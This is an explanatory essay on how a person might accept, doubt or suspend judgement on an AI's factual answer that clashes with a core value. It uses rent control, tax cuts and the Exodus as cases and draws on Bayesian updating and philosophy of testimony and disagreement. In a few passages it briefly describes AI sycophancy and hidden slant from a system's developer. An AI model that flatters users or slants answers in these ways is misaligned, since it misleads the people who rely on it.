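# When an AI's factual answer conflicts with a person's core values: accepting it, doubting the system, or deferring judgement

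## How can a fact from an AI conflict with a core value?

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now ask them what they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia or asked a well-read acquaintance. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of human writing. Its developer then trained it further to make its answers useful. Most answers trouble nobody, but occasionally one contradicts something a person has built part of their life on, or undercuts a reason they had for it.

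A *core value* is a moral, religious or political commitment that a person treats as part of who they are. Some core values are also *sacred values*, which their holders refuse to trade off against other goods, or even to weigh against them. The belief that nobody should ever sell a human organ, whatever the price and whoever benefits, is a sacred value. A deep commitment to low taxes is a core value but not a sacred one if the person would accept higher taxes in wartime.

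The other side of the conflict is a *factual output*, which is an AI system's statement, true or false, about how the world is. AI systems also make moral judgements ("rent control is unjust"), but those raise separate questions about moral expertise and are outside the scope of this report. Some statements, such as "this policy leaves people better off", combine description with approval. For these, only the part that evidence could in principle settle is relevant here.

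### Facts and oughts

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. On the usual reading of the passage, purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do; at least one premise must already be a value. For the same reason, a fact reported by an AI cannot refute a value by logic alone. To contradict "tenants ought to have secure homes", the fact would have to entail that it is not the case that tenants ought to have them, which is also a claim about what ought to be.

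Philosophers have proposed exceptions. John Searle argued in 1964 that the fact that someone has made a promise entails an obligation to keep it, and his critics replied that the institution of promising already includes a value. The principle that "ought" implies "can", which many moral philosophers accept, is more relevant here. Under this principle, nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a fact about what is impossible does cancel an obligation. People rarely hold a single value that is impossible to fulfil, but they more often hold two that can't both be fulfilled and don't see the conflict because of a factual belief.

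### When a value rests on a factual premise

Suppose a user supports rent control, the legal limits on what landlords may charge or how much they may raise rents. She asks an AI whether it makes housing affordable, and the AI replies that most economists disagree. She believes that cities should protect tenants of modest means and that rent control does this, so she concludes that cities should control rents. A factual finding can challenge only her belief that rent control protects these tenants. If it refutes that belief, her value survives but the policy loses its support. After years of leaflets and meetings, though, she may identify with the policy as much as with the value behind it. Advocates also link the policy to values. The Climate and Community Institute (2026), which wants Congress to cap rent increases nationally at no more than 3% a year, ties rents to people's ability to live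 "a decent, comfortable, and dignified life".

A second user, from the other side of American politics, believes that people are entitled to what they earn and that government should take as little of it as possible. He also believes that tax cuts pay for themselves because the growth they cause brings in enough revenue to cover the loss. He has heard this from officials. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, quoted in the Chicago Booth Review, said the 2017 tax plan "will pay for itself with growth" and with fewer deductions and loopholes. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a White House paper on a later tax law, is subtitled "Legislation for Historic Prosperity and Deficit Reduction". When he asks an AI whether tax cuts pay for themselves, it gives him the same reply, that most economists disagree.

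The figures people quote for economists' views on rent control come mostly from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which asks a panel of about forty prominent academic economists at American universities whether they agree with short statements, and how confident they are. The 2012 statement, in the Clark Center's *Rent Control*, was that local limits on rent increases, as in New York and San Francisco, had had a positive impact over three decades on the "amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing". Only 2% agreed, according to Fortune (2025), and 81% disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to Current Affairs' *Rent Control Is Fine, Actually*. More recently, the panel considered whether a four-year freeze on New York's stabilised rents would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Of the 41 economists who answered, 32 disagreed, 6 were uncertain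 and 3 agreed, according to the individual votes in the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*. The panel includes only professors at elite universities, not most economists, but a broader 1992 survey of American economists, cited in the visual essay *Rent Control*, found that 93% agreed that rent ceilings reduce the quantity and quality of housing.

Several panellists volunteered that rent control protects people who already have a controlled apartment, though none of these questions was about that. In the 2012 comments the Clark Center published, David Autor of MIT wrote that incumbent renters benefit from capped prices while new renters face fewer options. Eric Maskin of Harvard said much the same when the Clark Center asked in 2024 about President Biden's proposed 5% cap. The evidence in *Rent Control*, an essay against the policy, also supports this. When San Francisco extended rent control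 to small older buildings in 1994, tenants in them became about 20% more likely to stay at their address (3.5 percentage points, on a base of 18%), and the affected landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%. Across 112 published studies, controls lowered rents in controlled units by 9.4% on average and raised them in uncontrolled units by 4.8%. The UCLA Anderson Review describes the choice between protecting current tenants and making future rents more affordable as a "devil's trade-off".

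So an AI that told the first user "most economists disagree that rent control protects tenants" would misreport the surveys. Fortune's summary, that economists "universally" hate rent control, is less precise than the poll it is based on. A careful answer would say that rent control helps many sitting tenants, but that most economists on the panel deny that it increases the supply or quality of affordable housing. The user can keep her value after hearing that, but not the belief that rent control has no downside for other renters.

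The tax polls are even more lopsided. In June 2012 (date from Econlib, 2012), the panel considered whether cutting federal income tax rates "right now" would raise taxable income enough for total revenue to be higher within five years. In the Clark Center's results, nobody agreed, 71% disagreed, 8% were uncertain, and the rest gave no opinion or no answer. Edward Lazear, who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, was among those who disagreed. He saw little if any evidence that tax rates were above the level that maximises revenue. Five years later, in the Clark Center's *Tax Reforms*, 35 of 37 economists disagreed that President Trump's plan would likely pay for itself. According to notes beside their votes, the other two had misread the question and meant to strongly disagree. In 2024, 39 of 42 agreed in the Clark Center's *Tax Cuts Extension* that making the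 expiring 2017 cuts permanent would substantially increase deficits and debt.

The claim about revenue also leaves open whether the extension would measurably raise growth, on which opinion was much less settled. The Clark Center's *Fiscal Fictions?* reports that, weighted by confidence, 12% agreed that it would, 53% disagreed and 36% were uncertain. A person can also accept the point about revenue and still favour tax cuts. William McBride of the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, found that the 2025 law would boost output but impose large fiscal costs, even after counting the revenue from growth. The second user can still want lower taxes on those terms, but he then has to say what he would accept in extra borrowing or reduced spending. He didn't have to make that choice while he believed that tax cuts pay for themselves. The choice is harder for someone who holds low taxation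 as a sacred value, because he has refused to weigh it against other things.

### When the belief is part of the commitment

With other commitments, the factual belief is part of the value itself, so no separate value would remain if the person gave up the belief. Suppose an observant Jew believes that the Exodus happened as scripture tells it, with about 600,000 men, besides women and children, leaving Egypt. He asks an AI about the archaeology, and it answers that excavators have found no direct evidence of a departure on that scale and that most scholars doubt it took place in that form. At the Passover meal, families read that each person should see themselves as having personally come out of Egypt. For this man, remembering the Exodus is a large part of being Jewish, rather than a premise in an argument for being Jewish.

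If the evidence persuaded the rent-control supporter, she could pursue the same end through housing vouchers or public building. A believer whose faith depends on the Exodus having happened as told has no such substitute. Many Jews and Christians, however, read the story as a memory of something smaller, or as true in a way that does not depend on numbers, and the AI's answer would do little to challenge their faith. Whether a factual output conflicts with a core value therefore depends on how a person holds that value, which cannot be determined from the output alone. A people's shared identity can depend on an account of its origins in the same way, and a secular doctrine can also become tied to identity. For example, "Tax cuts pay for themselves" may begin as an economic estimate and become a way for members of a party to recognise one another.

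### When considering the claim feels disloyal

Sometimes the conflict starts before the person has formed any view of the evidence. Suppose the first user organises tenants for a living. She has heard "rent control reduces supply" at every hearing, always from the landlords' lawyers. The claim may be compatible with everything she wants for her members, as the surveys suggest, but seriously asking whether it is true feels like siding with the landlords. A religious believer may feel the same way about considering archaeological evidence, or a sister about considering the evidence against her brother in a criminal trial.

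The same sentence from an AI can conflict with different people's values in any of these ways, and with one person's values in more than one. A rough test is for the person to imagine that the claim is true. If they would then look for another policy, the claim has undermined a premise. If they would feel that they had lost part of themselves, the belief was part of the commitment. If they resist imagining it at all, loyalty is probably the reason.

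### Accepting, doubting and deferring

A person who receives such an answer has three responses open to them, and the terms need fixing because everyday usage blurs them.

*Accepting* means moving one's belief some or all of the way towards what the AI said. The tax-cut supporter who was nearly certain and is now only fairly confident has partly accepted the answer, even if he would still say he disagrees. *Doubting the system* means attributing the unwelcome answer to a fault in the AI, such as an error, a bias, or someone having set it up to manipulate him. That explanation may be correct, or it may be motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. *Deferring judgement* means putting off a verdict on the claim, perhaps until one has read the San Francisco study or talked to an expert, or with no date in mind.

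A person can combine these responses. Suppose the second user was 90% confident in his belief and expected the AI to be right on such questions 90% of the time. After the answer, he might lower his confidence in the belief to 70% and his estimate of the AI's reliability to 80%. The surprising answer is evidence about both the budget and the AI, so he can reasonably revise both estimates.

He can also respond differently to different parts of the same answer. "Most economists disagree" is a claim about economists, and its truth doesn't depend on what tax cuts do to revenue. The article in Current Affairs acknowledges that economists are nearly unanimous on the rent question but argues that they are wrong. A reader who agrees with the article accepts the AI's report of what economists think and still rejects the conclusion it seemed to support. Similarly, the Exodus believer might accept that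 excavators have found nothing but defer judgement on what that means.

A user who says "I'll defer on this" could mean either of two nearly opposite things, because to "defer" can mean to postpone a decision or to take an expert's word. *Deference* is the second of these, believing a claim because a source one judges more reliable asserts it, whereas someone who defers judgement doesn't settle on a belief.

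### An unusual messenger

How a person responds to a fact depends partly on who tells them. With human sources, people are used to asking what the speaker stands to gain. In his comment on the Clark Center's 2024 rent-cap poll, Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago warned that a self-interested party had sponsored the literature review he was citing, but added that the facts were pretty clear in this case anyway. He could allow for the sponsor's motive because he knew about it. An AI doesn't rent out apartments or run for office, which can make it look impartial but also leaves the listener with no definite motive to allow for.

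However, the company that built and owns the system chose much of what it learned from, trained it towards some kinds of answer and away from others, and has customers, investors and governments to think about. A newspaper has an owner too, but its readers can learn over the years which way the paper leans, and they can all inspect the same printed page. The company may not have influenced an AI's answer about taxes at all, but if it did, that influence is much harder to trace.

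The source of the AI's claim is also unclear. A book has an author, a date and usually a list of references. An expert has training and a record, and can explain how she reached her view. When an AI states from memory that most economists reject rent control, the user cannot tell whether the claim comes from the panel's votes, a news story that overstated them, or a campaign page. Many systems now search the web and attach links, which makes their answers much easier to check. However, the links do not show why the system picked those pages, and an AI's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer.

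In theory, a friend is the messenger least like an AI. The friend knows which subjects hurt, and the listener knows the friend's loyalties, so the listener may consider "I'm on your side, but this isn't true" from a friend when they wouldn't from a stranger. Some AI systems imitate a friend's manner, and some store details about the user between conversations.

Unlike a book, an AI can give different answers to different people. The phrasing of the question, earlier messages, stored memories, hidden instructions from the AI company or an app-maker, and some built-in randomness all affect the answer. Some of this variation is ordinary tact or relevance, but some may be sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they appear to believe or want to hear. If the tenants' organiser and her landlord ask the same system the same question on the same evening, they may get different answers and won't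 know it unless they compare them.

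## When does an AI's word outweigh a conviction?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, published a thought experiment about a trustworthy AI that makes an unbelievable claim. He started from anosognosia, a condition in which some people with damage to the right half of the brain lose the use of their left arm but sincerely deny it. One patient, seeing that the arm did not move, said that it was her daughter's and that her daughter had borrowed her wedding ring. Yudkowsky wondered whether all humans might share a similar defect, overlooking the same plain fact and inventing excuses whenever it came up, with no healthy doctor to challenge them.

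He asked readers to imagine that they had built an AI, inspected its workings, and found no capacity for rationalising and no intention to deceive. Its subsystems differ in design and catch each other's mistakes. The AI has claimed 99% certainty a couple of hundred times and been wrong exactly twice, so its calibration at that level (the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true) is about perfect. It now makes an outrageous claim with 99.9% confidence. It has observed this with its cameras and confirmed it from a hundred other sources, and it thinks that human brains automatically deny it. He then asked for the craziest claim of this kind that the builder should believe.

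Yudkowsky argues that the AI's builder may have better reason to trust the AI than to trust himself, because he has examined the AI's thinking and tracked its accuracy, and he knows that human brains can fail in ways their owners cannot detect. His sense that the AI's claim is absurd doesn't help him decide, because he would have the same sense if the claim were true and a fault in his brain kept him from seeing it. Yudkowsky said he would believe the AI if it told him that all human beings have tails, or that people run a second civilisation in their sleep and forget it every morning, but he would not believe that 2 + 2 = 3.

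Most of the several hundred replies tried to invent a stranger claim, but some readers argued with Yudkowsky. One pointed out that the announcement about tails had two possible explanations. Either everyone has a tail, or the AI is a glorified chatbot and its builder, after years of work on it, has deceived himself about how well it did in the tests. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to deceive yourself about some tests. If the AI had made money on the stock market for months while its builder read comics, a builder who distrusted it would have to suppose that he had been doing the trading himself. The reader replied that he had also seen that people don't have tails, and if that was a hallucination, the profits might be one too. The reader seems right, because the builder knows the AI's record only through the same eyes and memory he would have to distrust to believe its claim. Another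 reader proposed a general limit, that nobody should accept a claim less plausible than the possibility that the AI is malfunctioning. He added that this limit cannot be very high because people write software so badly.

The checks on the AI might also share the blind spot. A reader imagined the AI asking its builder why he had given it a denial mechanism, and the builder answering that perhaps his own had kept him from noticing. Someone else recalled a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, that secretly added a back door to the login program. It also added that behaviour to new versions of itself, so inspecting the source code revealed nothing. Current language models learn from human writing, so a mistake all the writers made could pass into the model and into every human test of it.

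Other claims remove the grounds for believing them. If the builder accepted the AI's answer that his memories were false, he could no longer rely on his memory of having tested the AI.

Another objection concerned the comparison with a stroke. A stroke damages a part of the brain that other parts have learned to rely on over a lifetime. A defect present from birth would have met more resistance as the brain developed, so a blind spot shared by everyone may be less likely than the stroke cases suggest.

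People also differ in which claims they find incredible. One reader could think of almost no political, economic or moral claim that he would find implausible coming from the AI. His one exception was the claim that one of the world's existing religions is true, which is among the firmest beliefs of billions of people.

### A record earned on ordinary claims

Two hundred claims are a short record for judging a statement made with 99.9% confidence. With two errors in 200, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 3.6% (the 95% confidence interval). The AI also made all of those claims with 99% confidence. An AI that is 99.9% accurate makes only one mistake per thousand claims on average, so the builder would need to check several hundred claims made with 99.9% confidence before he could reliably distinguish that accuracy from 99%.

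A longer record would still leave a selection problem, since the builder is asking about this claim because it sounds incredible. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 claims at 99% confidence, and 9,900 are true. Half of the 100 errors sound incredible, since false statements often clash with other things people know, but only 1 in 200 true claims does. Then about 50 true claims and 50 false ones sound incredible, and a user who meets one should give it even odds of being true, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. The figures are invented, but the effect appears whenever errors sound incredible more often than truths do.

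Whether it applies to Yudkowsky's AI depends on what that AI has already taken into account. If the AI has considered everything that makes the claim look absurd to people and is still 99.9% sure, the builder's incredulity adds nothing. His incredulity may be informative if he knows something the AI doesn't. In the story, the AI expects him to refuse to believe it, which suggests that it has allowed for this. But conspiracy theorists also predict that people will refuse to believe them, and that doesn't make their theories more likely. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wanted the AI to explain why nobody notices a tail, which has weight and a blood supply and would presumably hurt to cut off. Another said that his belief would depend on how well the AI answered follow-up questions.

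Ordinary users can't inspect an AI's code, and doing so might not help them much. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, to argue that scientists can rely on a system whose inner workings nobody understands, provided that researchers have compellingly established its reliability by empirical means *for a given context*. Users can easily overlook this condition when a general-purpose chatbot has been right about train times, recipes and the boiling point of ethanol. Those answers give them some reason to think that it is competent, but very little reason to think that it has no slant, a systematic lean towards one side of a dispute, on taxes or religion, because a slanted system would have given the same answers.

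### Updating on the claim and the source together

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can handle both worries at once. Suppose a supporter of tax cuts is 95% sure that they pay for themselves. His prior for the opposite claim, the probability he gives it before asking an AI, is 5%. The AI then tells him that they don't pay for themselves.

He thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is reliable on such questions. If it is, it will assert this claim 99% of the time when the claim is true and 1% of the time when it is false. He also thinks there is a 10% chance that it is slanted against tax cuts, in which case it will assert the claim 90% of the time whether or not it is true. The AI can be reliable or slanted and the claim can be true or false, which makes four combinations. He multiplies the chance of each combination by the chance that it would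 produce this answer.

| | AI is reliable (0.9) | AI is slanted (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true (0.05)** | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.04455 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00450 |
| **Claim is false (0.95)** | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00855 | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.08550 |

The four products add up to 0.1431, which was the probability of his getting this answer. His new belief in the claim is the sum of the top row divided by that total, 0.04905 / 0.1431, or about 34%, almost seven times what it was. His new trust in the AI is the sum of the left-hand column divided by the same total, 0.0531 / 0.1431, or about 37%, down from 90%. The most likely combination, at about 60%, is now that the AI is slanted and the claim is false.

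Another user has the same opinion of the AI but no view about tax cuts, so her prior is 50%. Her four products are 0.4455 and 0.045 if the claim is true, and 0.0045 and 0.045 if it is false. They add up to 0.54. She ends up about 91% sure of the claim, and her trust in the AI falls only to 83%.

Both users made the same calculation on the same evidence. For each of them, the answer was about 9.9 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, and they ended far apart because they started far apart. Doubting the system can therefore be rational, since a person who hears something he has good reason to think false, from a source he already partly distrusted, should trust that source less. But he should also become more confident that the claim is true. If the tax-cut supporter cut his trust in the AI to 37% but stayed at 5% on tax cuts, he would be treating the answer as evidence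 only about the AI, when it was also evidence about taxes.

In this example, the chance of slant limits the AI's influence far more than the chance of honest mistakes. If the reliable kind of AI never made an error, the factor of 9.9 would rise only to 11. If instead the chance of slant fell from 10% to 1%, the factor would rise to about 52, and the tax-cut supporter would end up at 73%.

He can therefore learn about tax cuts by testing the AI on an unrelated topic. Suppose he fears the AI leans left, and he asks it about rent control. He expects a reliable system to report economists' criticisms of the policy 95% of the time and a left-leaning one only 30% of the time. If the AI does report them, his trust in it recovers from 37% to about 65%, and his belief in its claim about tax cuts rises from 34% to about 56%.

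A second AI may help much less than he would expect. If it gives the same answer and its chance of slant is independent of the first one's, he reaches about 84% confidence. If the two systems are always slanted together, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, he reaches only about 38%. The 10% chance of slant used here is only an illustration, and the rate for real systems would have to be measured.

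### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule works with any starting probability. The supporter's 5% might come from years of reading about tax revenue, or from how much he wants taxes to be low. It deserves the influence it had in the calculation if it comes from his reading, but none if it comes from his values, because what he wants doesn't change how much revenue a tax cut brings in.

Suppose his evidence alone, without the wish, would have put him at 50% on the claim. After the AI's answer, he should then have ended with 91% belief in the claim and 83% trust in the AI. His values account for the whole drop to 34% and 37%, so he suspects the AI of slant in part because he disliked its answer. That suspicion affects how he treats later answers. If the same AI gives him another unwelcome answer to which he had assigned 5%, on a subject where the same slant would operate, his belief in that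 answer rises only to about 8% and his trust in the AI falls to about 4%. Although he has followed Bayes' rule throughout, he almost disregards the AI after two answers.

The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly describes a similar effect between people in *Online Papers*, an annotated list of his work. Psychologists have found that two people who disagree about, for example, whether capital punishment deters crime tend to move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence. Each may think he is only being careful with weak studies. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether they had grounds for their first opinions that were independent of wanting them to be true.

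In practice, the two kinds of reason are hard to separate. A person could ask how likely he would think the claim was if the same evidence favoured the other party, or if the claim were about tax policy in a country he had no feelings about. His answer will be rough, and he may think himself more impartial than he is.

Evidence for a belief still counts when the belief is precious to the person who holds it. An observant Jew who believes in the Exodus as scripture describes it has the testimony of a long tradition. The twelfth-century philosopher Judah Halevi defended that tradition on the grounds that a whole people claimed to have witnessed the events at Sinai and passed the account down to their descendants. Historians can reply that traditions grow over time and that the account was written long after the events it describes. This is a dispute about evidence, and the believer can give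 his side whatever weight it deserves, but he can't give it extra weight because losing the belief would be painful.

Values can rightly influence what a person decides to do. A tenants' organiser might reasonably want very strong evidence against rent control before she abandons a campaign that is keeping people in their homes, since a mistake would do them serious harm. She can say so and still admit that the claim against rent control is probably true. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral stakes can also affect how much evidence a person needs before *believing* something, for instance that her brother committed a crime. Even on that view, the stakes usually make her slower to reach a firm belief without making him any more likely to be innocent.

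### Replacing one's own reasons

So far the user has combined the AI's answer with his own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks this is sometimes a mistake. Her account of epistemic authority adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On this account, a person who judges that someone else is more likely than she is to get the truth about a question should let that person's testimony *replace* her own reasons for and against, rather than add it to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that the replaced reasons still support other beliefs outside the authority's scope.

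The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions in some field the authority is right 95% of the time and the listener 70%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, made up of 28.5% where the authority is right and 3.5% where the listener is, so when they disagree the authority is about eight times as likely to be right. Unless the listener can recognise the few questions on which she is right, overruling the authority will make her right less often, even if she does it only occasionally.

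This gives preemption some force against convictions. Zagzebski discusses a case, raised by four reviewers, of a father who can't bring himself to believe that his son has died in a war. He could make his beliefs consistent again by rejecting everything that conflicts with the one he wants to keep. But he would have to keep inventing reasons why sources he had always trusted were no longer trustworthy, and why each new source was also mistaken. In her view, he is no longer trying to believe what is true. People who doubt an AI can apply this test to themselves. If they find themselves claiming that the AI is biased, that the newspaper is biased too, and that the economist who used to be on their side has sold out, they are probably protecting the belief.

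An AI, however, is not yet in the same position as the father's sources, which he still judged trustworthy after all his earlier reflection. Preemption applies only once a person has reasonably judged that the source is more likely to be right than she is. The theory doesn't specify whether a particular chatbot meets this condition on a particular subject.

Rico Hauswald, a German philosopher, has argued that some AI systems qualify as authorities, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that there are good reasons to think so, but rejects preemption, in which a person replaces her own reasons with the authority's verdict. An AI that is usually right may come to look infallible, and users may wrongly assume that it has already considered their reasons. It can also help to shape what they read, which makes it harder for them to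 notice that it has misled them, and it rarely shows the hesitation that would give away an uncertain human expert. A person who relies on the verdict alone may also not know why it is true. Christoph Jäger had already objected in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption for human authorities, which he calls a "Hobbesian approach", leads to problematic results.

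Lange's alternative is to treat an AI's answer as a weighty reason alongside one's own. The user should normally defer to a recognised AI authority, but should withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees;
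- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The list doesn't include an answer being unwelcome or offending a value. The conditions are still loose enough for a determined person to use as an excuse. Someone who wants to withhold deference from an AI on taxes can find a screenshot of a biased answer in a few minutes, and the bias condition doesn't specify how much evidence of bias is enough. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. That leaves less room for excuses, but it also gives bad authorities more protection.

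For now, the dispute may matter more to doctors than to chatbot users. Lange thinks that few current AI systems will easily meet the standard for authority. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, in work summarised in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, argue that AI systems, including large language models, cannot be epistemic experts and have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, argues that revising concepts such as authority to suit AI does little to settle the important questions. Whether or not the system counts as an authority, the user who wants to know about tax cuts needs to know how often it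 is right about questions like his and which way it errs.

### Convictions surer than any argument

The English philosopher G. E. Moore offered a different defence of conviction. Sceptics had argued that nobody can know that an external world exists. Moore held up his hands and said that here was one hand and here another, so there were at least two external things. He was surer of this than of any premise in the sceptics' arguments, so he concluded that one of their premises must be false. The American philosopher David Lewis later used the term "Moorean fact" for something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it.

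Kelly, who has defended Moore's kind of response against the charge of dogmatism, examined this idea in a 2005 paper on whether the sceptic can win. He holds there that when a general principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, one should keep the judgement and give up the principle. Applied to AI, the reply would be that some beliefs are more certain than the reliability of any machine. The Bayesian example supports this. If the tax-cut supporter's AI told him that he had no hands, and he gave that a prior of 0.01%, his belief in it would rise only to about 0.1%, while his trust in the AI would fall to about 9%. Yudkowsky's refusal to believe that 2 + 2 = 3 is a similar response.

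Moore's critics say that he relies too heavily on the plausibility of common sense. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Susanna Rinard starts from the widely accepted view that science can overturn common sense, as it did the once obvious belief that the earth stood still. She argues that scientific arguments depend on philosophical assumptions, so when one succeeds, its assumptions must deserve more belief than the common-sense view it defeats. A purely philosophical argument with equally good premises could then succeed too. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails, though, as the title indicates, sceptics will rarely win.

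Even if Kelly is right and Rinard wrong, the Moorean reply protects few core values from an AI's factual answer. Moore was answering philosophical arguments, whereas an AI's claim that tax cuts lose revenue rests on budget records and economic studies. Most of Moore's defenders accept that such evidence can overturn common sense. A person must also know a Moorean fact better than the case against it, and caring about it more is not enough. He knows very well that he has hands and where he slept last night, but his political commitment gives him no better knowledge than anyone else of how a tax cut affects federal revenue.

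Religious belief is a harder case. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued that belief in God can be knowledge without resting on any argument, if God has given people a faculty for perceiving the divine. Someone who accepts this might be as sure of God as Moore was of his hands, and could reasonably remain so whatever an AI said. It would be much harder to show that this faculty also reveals historical facts, such as how many people left Egypt in the Exodus.

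### Evidence that one's own judgement is skewed

Moore's reply assumes that a person can tell which of his beliefs he knows best. The stroke patient would have said that she knew her own arm. In a standard philosophical example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach an airport, then learns that at her altitude a lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning without her noticing. She now has a reason to be less sure of her answer, even though she has learned nothing new about the fuel. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has handled the evidence.

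An AI's unwelcome answer can work in the same way. It is evidence about tax cuts, but it also shows the supporter that a source he thought fairly reliable disagrees with him on a subject where he strongly wants a particular answer. He should seriously consider that this wish may have affected how he weighed the evidence. Disagreement with other people has long seemed to be a reason for this kind of self-doubt. Kelly (2006) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who observed that when two minds conflict, there must be error somewhere. Sidgwick's confidence weakened if he had no more reason to suspect the other mind than his own.

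Adam Elga, Richard Feldman and David Christensen are associated with what Kelly calls the Equal Weight View, on which a person should give the opinion of an equally qualified and informed "peer" as much weight as their own. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less sure of their answers, including the one who was right.

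In Elga's version, which also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself, a person estimates how likely the adviser is to be right if the two disagree, before thinking through the disputed question. If the tax-cut supporter would have said beforehand that an AI like this one would be right four times out of five when they disagreed about tax revenue, he should now be 80% confident in its answer. He ended at 34% in the Bayesian example because he used his opinion about tax cuts to decide how far to trust the AI. This violates a principle that Christensen calls Independence, which requires people to set aside their own reasoning about a disputed question when judging someone else's reliability on it. Without this principle, anyone could dismiss any critic on the ground that the critic was wrong.

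Kelly rejects Independence, and some cases support him. If an AI insisted that the United States had no federal income tax, a user should conclude that something was wrong with the AI, and the obvious basis for that conclusion is what he knows about the tax. A defender of Independence can answer that the user has separate evidence, such as his payslip and the opinion of everybody he might ask. On contested questions, the user usually has less of this evidence, and his confidence depends more on his own weighing of the arguments. Independence seems more reasonable in those cases, at least for someone who knows that he wants a particular answer.

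Lackey (2010) proposes a middle position in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*. A person need not revise a belief if he holds it with a high degree of *justified* confidence and also has "personal information" about his own state that he lacks about the other party's. In the restaurant, for example, he might know that he is sober, is not joking and has checked the sum twice. The disagreement is then a reason to trust the other party less, much as the user lost trust in the AI in the Bayesian example. But personal information is weakest where core values are involved, because it is harder for a person to tell whether party loyalty has affected his reading of the evidence than whether he has been drinking.

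Core values also tend to come in groups, which makes it easier to avoid the conclusion. Elga discusses two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate. Each thinks the other is wrong about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions, so neither regards the other as a peer, and the Equal Weight View doesn't require either to give way. The tax-cut supporter could treat an AI the same way. If he thinks it is also wrong about government spending, regulation and the minimum wage, he will say that its record in economics is poor. But he has judged that record by the same group of opinions that its answers contradict. He would do better to judge it on economic questions whose answers have since become clear, including some his opponents got wrong, and to decide how far he trusts it before he asks about tax cuts.

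## When is it right to defer judgement?

The tax-cut supporter in the Bayesian example ended up 34% sure of the AI's claim, with 37% trust in the AI. Given those figures, he might well say that he doesn't know yet and will come back to the question. That could be his most careful response, or a way of never thinking about it again.

### Keeping a question open

Deferring judgement takes more than having no opinion. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, a settled indecision about which answer is true. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it. Having thought about the question isn't enough either. In another of her examples, a reader starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery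 trial in 1970, but drops the question when the plumber arrives. He has no belief either way, but he hasn't suspended judgement, because he has only stopped thinking about it.

Deferring judgement also differs from being 50% sure. Someone who knows nothing about the ten horses in a race gives each a 10% chance of winning, and she is as undecided about each horse as about a coin toss. Friedman allows that a person can favour one answer and still suspend judgement. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, agrees with her that no exact degree of confidence amounts to suspension. The tax-cut supporter can therefore be 34% sure and still undecided, but deferring judgement doesn't entitle him to go back to 5%.

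In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) ties suspending judgement to inquiry. She argues that someone who suspends judgement keeps the question on their agenda and stays alert to information that bears on it, just as officials who suspend a match because of rain, rather than cancelling it, plan to restart it. Someone who shrugs a question off hasn't suspended judgement. But people can suspend judgement without actively working on the question, as when a detective has run out of leads on how a thief escaped but keeps the question open.

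Matthew McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, gives a rival account, on which suspending judgement means putting it off until some condition holds. He has also objected that a person might find the present evidence too messy, stop inquiring, and plan to return to the question next year. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, replies that suspension resembles curiosity, which can last a long time without leading to any search. On either account, a person who has dropped a question for good isn't deferring judgement on it. Flamini (2024) describes a looser kind of suspension, a mental act compatible with still believing. That might suit the observant Jew, who could study the history of the Exodus without giving up his belief in the meantime.

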